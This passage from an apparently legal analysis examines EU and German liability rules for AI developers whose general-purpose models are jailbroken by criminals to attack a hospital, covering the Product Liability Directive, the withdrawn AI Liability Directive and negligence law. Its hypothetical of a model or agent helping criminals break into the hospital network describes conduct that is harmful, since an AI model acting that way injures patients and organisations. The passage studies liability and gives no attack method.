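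The result could also depend on the country, because member states may depart from this defence. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Reed Smith also found that Finland and Sweden proposed a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" test, which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or more lenient national rules.

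A developer cannot exclude its liability to victims by contract, and national law may not cap the amount. Victims must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market.

### Who supports the new rules and who objects

The argument over these rules has been especially visible in Germany, which passed its law in October 2026. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release on the vote, presented the law as the latest in a series of improvements in consumer protection. The case for consumers is largely that people injured by complex products often cannot find out what went wrong, and the company that knows has no reason to tell them.

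Industry objects to the cost of the new rules. BDI, the main German industry federation, criticised the extension of liability to software in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), but welcomed the government's decision not to go beyond the EU rules. In *Product liability extended*, DIHK, the national body for chambers of commerce, expects more litigation and highlights the disclosure duties and the absence of liability ceilings. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, drew attention to the burden on component manufacturers, a group that would include many model developers.

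Scholars are more concerned about uncertainty. Danda reports that contributors to the German collection broadly agree that the disclosure and proof rules create ambiguities, and warns that compensation for lost data could expand liability unpredictably. Industry's fear of a wave of claims seems exaggerated, at least for criminal misuse. The patient would need to identify the model, prove that it was defective, which the recitals make contestable, and link the defect to an injury that criminals caused on purpose. Claims over ordinary software faults face fewer of these obstacles.

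### Which countries and which models

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many will be late. When Reed Smith surveyed all 27 with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had prepared draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Because a directive binds states rather than companies, victims in a country that misses the deadline must rely on existing national law. Courts there should interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

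Germany's law applies from 9 December and is the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), followed the Directive closely. It listed software as a product and included the rule that a third party's act does not reduce liability, but did not specify whether that rule covers attacks made with a product. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that the courts will have to decide when software faults give rise to claims.

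The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left products released on that day under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. Every model already on sale remains under the 1985 rules, even if criminals use it against a hospital in 2028. In that case, the employee's claim for destroyed files would probably fail, and the patient could not rely on the new presumptions.

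The Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and recital 40 applies the same principle to software updates. A modification is generally substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new hazard. An update that gave an older model much stronger hacking abilities might meet that test, but a routine fix would not.

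## Proof of fault: the AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The hospital cannot recover its lost revenue under the product liability rules, and the patient has no claim under them if the model was not defective. Both can still sue the developer for negligence under national law. The AI Liability Directive would have made negligence easier to prove. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, together with the new Product Liability Directive, and withdrew it in 2025.

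### What a victim has to prove

In a fault-based claim, the victim usually has to prove that the defendant was careless or meant harm, and that this caused the damage. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) says AI makes this harder because the system comes between a person's conduct and the damage, and outsiders often cannot tell why it produced a given output. The cost of finding out may stop victims from suing at all.

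In the hospital case, the patient would have to prove four things:

1. The developer broke a duty of care, for instance by skipping adversarial testing.
2. Because of this, the model helped the criminals when it would otherwise have refused.
3. That help got them into the network.
4. The break-in delayed the patient's care and caused the injury.

Hospital records and a police investigation may prove the last point, but proving the first two requires test results and account logs that only the developer has.

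The proposal dealt only with problems of proof and left national law to define fault and decide which losses count. But any victim, including a company, could have used it for any loss that national law compensates. It would also have applied to all damage after the deadline for writing it into national law, however old the AI system was. If it had been in force by 2028, it would have covered an attack carried out that year with a model from 2025, which the new product liability rules do not.

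### Disclosure and the presumption of causation

Article 3 would have allowed courts to order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. A victim could have applied before suing only if the company had refused a request for the evidence and the victim presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. During a lawsuit, the court could also have ordered disclosure from a company that was not a defendant, if the victim had first made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care, but the defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

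None of this would have helped the patient, because the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. A general chatbot or coding agent is usually not high-risk, even if criminals use it to attack a hospital. The patient therefore has better access to evidence under the Product Liability Directive, which is not limited to high-risk systems.

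Article 4 would have let a court presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The claimant first had to prove a breach of a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". A developer that ignored reports of a jailbreak might have breached such a duty, but one that filed a document late would not have. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, which the patient could argue if ordinary testing would have found the jailbreak. The claimant then had to prove that the output gave rise to the damage. The presumption also covered systems that were not high-risk, but only if the court thought the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the link between fault and output.

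For high-risk systems, a claimant suing the provider could rely only on breaches of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The presumption of a causal link did not apply if the provider showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove that link.

In the hospital case, Article 4 would have helped with only the second of the patient's four points. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, calls this division of causation artificial. The Commission seems to have assumed that victims can easily show that a system caused harm and struggle only to show why it behaved as it did. Bertolini argues that it can be just as hard to tell whether a person or a machine caused the harm when they carry out a task together. A cyberattack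 is a good example because criminals may combine a model's output with stolen passwords and ordinary hacking tools.

### When the model only gives advice

Recital 15 of the proposal would have excluded many cases of misuse. It says there is no need to cover damage caused by a human assessment followed by a human act, where the AI system "only provided information or advice". The reasoning is that the victim can then trace the damage to a person, much as in a case without AI.

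If the criminals asked the model how to exploit a flaw in the hospital's software and then typed the commands themselves, the recital would probably have excluded the patient's claim. The outcome is less clear if the model wrote a working attack program and the criminals ran it, because such a program is more than advice, but a person still decided to use it.

An agent that carried out the attack itself would probably have fallen outside the exclusion. The criminals would choose the hospital and give the instruction, but the agent would then search the network, choose which flaws to exploit and break in. The human act would therefore precede the AI's output, whereas the recital describes one that follows it. The developer could still argue that the damage is easy to trace to the people who gave the order. That is true of the criminals' own guilt, but it does not explain why the model carried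 out the order, which is the kind of question the presumption was meant to help with.

### General-purpose models and the 2024 study

The proposal came two months before the release of ChatGPT and before lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models to the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission updated the text to match the final Act, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The updated version, in a Council of the European Union document, still limited disclosure to high-risk systems and did not mention the duties in Article 55. A claimant might have argued that Article 55 imposed a duty of care under EU law, but would have had to persuade a court that the duty was directly intended to protect against the injury.

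The law professor Philipp Hacker tried to close this gap in a study that the Parliament's research service published in September 2024. He had already criticised the Commission's approach as "half-hearted" in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022). The new study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024), recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and eventually replacing it with a regulation on liability for all software.

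Under this plan, courts could have ordered the developer of a general-purpose system to disclose evidence. Most claimants seeking disclosure would have had to show only that they had suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. A breach of Article 55 would also have triggered the presumption of causation. According to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, this covered the duties to evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks and document incidents. In the hospital case, the patient could have obtained the test results and, if they revealed a breach of Article 55, relied on the presumption that the breach had led to the harmful output.

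MediaLaws objected that a duty to mitigate "possible systemic risks" was too vague to support such a presumption, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use. The objection was fair in 2024, when the Code of Practice was only a first draft, but it is weaker now that the final Code specifies what mitigation involves.

### How the Commission withdrew the proposal

The Commission's work programme of 11 February 2025 listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

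The announcement came just after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal was already in trouble. MediaLaws reports that France, Italy and Denmark had repeated their objections at a Council meeting in November 2024, and that there were calls to drop the proposal entirely. In Parliament, the internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary and wanted the legal affairs committee to propose its rejection. Poland, however, wanted to continue the work during its Council presidency in the first half of 2025, according to the European Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*.

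### The dispute over the withdrawal

The main argument for withdrawal was that the new product liability rules had made the directive unnecessary. In *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, the law firm Reed Smith argued that those rules and ordinary civil law should suffice. Technology companies had pushed for simpler regulation, and ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that industry representatives said the decision could "clean up the patchwork" of AI rules.

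Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the file through Parliament, called the Commission's plan to withdraw the directive a "strategic mistake", as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. In July 2024 he had acknowledged the directive's overlap with product liability but still saw enough "loopholes" to justify going ahead. Consumer organisations had wanted more than the Commission offered. In its consultation of 2021 and 2022, they strongly supported both easier proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate, though some smaller firms supported easier proof.

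Hacker's study supports Voss's view of the gaps. According to a summary on the legal site LexBlog, the study found that product liability does not cover discrimination, violations of other fundamental rights, or the financial losses and work property that make up most of the hospital's claim. The argument that the new rules suffice is therefore hard to defend for organisations, but more plausible for an injured patient.

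Both sides also cited legal fragmentation. Virkkunen argued for the Commission that the directive would have led to different rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had argued the opposite, warning that without EU action companies and victims would face 27 different liability regimes. Virkkunen had a point, because the proposal relied on national definitions of fault and let countries keep rules more favourable to victims, but withdrawing it left all 27 regimes in place.

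Bertolini rejected both positions in a study published while the withdrawal was under way, predicting that without the directive each country would develop its own rules, which would later be hard to harmonise. Adopting the directive unchanged would be even worse, Bertolini argued, because a weak EU law would do little for victims and would hinder a better one. Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk systems, under which victims would not have to prove fault or a defect. The provider, or the business using the system, would compensate the victim, insure itself against the cost and recover money from other companies where appropriate. Only force majeure, and perhaps recklessness by the victim, would excuse it from liability.

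That regime would not have covered the hospital case either, because it was also limited to high-risk systems. Part of Bertolini's second choice, a fault-based rule, suits misuse better. This part, borrowed from a text Parliament adopted in 2020, would keep the operator liable when a third party interferes with the system and changes how it works. In the 2020 text, this applied if the third party could not be traced or could not pay, which is often true of cybercriminals. But a court would still have to accept that a jailbreak counts as interference, and lawmakers would have to extend the rule beyond high-risk systems.

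For criminal misuse of general-purpose models, the withdrawal of the 2022 proposal was a smaller loss than critics of the withdrawal suggest, because the proposal offered no disclosure in such cases and only a partial presumption. The greater loss was the chance to add Hacker's amendments.

### Suing under national law

Victims now have to rely on national negligence law, usually that of the country where the damage occurred. If the same criminals attack hospitals in three countries, three sets of rules may apply. Some countries also have strict liability for hazardous activities, but it is uncertain whether offering a model that can hack would count as one.

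German law shows how a negligence claim might work. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code requires a person who negligently injures someone's body, health or property to pay compensation. Section 823(2) requires the same of a person who culpably breaks a law intended to protect others. A claimant using the second rule need not persuade the court what a careful developer would have done, because the law that the defendant broke already sets the standard of conduct. The second rule can also cover purely financial loss, which the first does not, so it matters most to the hospital.

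The outcome then depends on whether Article 55 of the AI Act is a protective law, meaning one intended at least in part to protect individuals or a particular group against the kind of harm that occurred. The product liability rules raise the same dispute over whether Article 55 protects individual patients. On the protective-law question, the developer can also point out that the Commission enforces the article, and the patient can reply that one law can protect both the public and individuals.

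The diesel emissions litigation gives the patient some support. In March 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU rules on approving cars also protect individual buyers, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers to claim under section 823(2) from manufacturers that were merely negligent. However, the EU court relied on the certificate of conformity that each buyer receives with the car, and Article 55 creates no comparable link between a developer and a patient. A German court could plausibly treat the duty to mitigate systemic risks as protecting people from physical injury, but it would be much harder to justify finding that the duty also protects a hospital's revenue.

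If Article 55 does not qualify, the patient can still sue under section 823(1). German courts expect anyone who creates a source of danger to take reasonable precautions for the safety of others, and a judge could use the Code of Practice to decide which precautions are reasonable for a developer.

In German law, a criminal's deliberate act does not automatically break the chain of causation. Courts ask whether the duty was meant to prevent that kind of harm. German traffic rules, for example, require drivers to secure a parked car against unauthorised use, so theft is what the duty is meant to prevent. A duty to make a model resist misuse is similar, because it would have little purpose if every crime excused the developer.

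The patient would find it harder to show that proper care would have prevented the attack. The developer can argue that even if it had tested the model carefully, the criminals would have found another way past the model's refusals. To answer this, the patient would need to know how the jailbreak worked, whether standard tests would have caught it and how quickly the developer could have fixed it.
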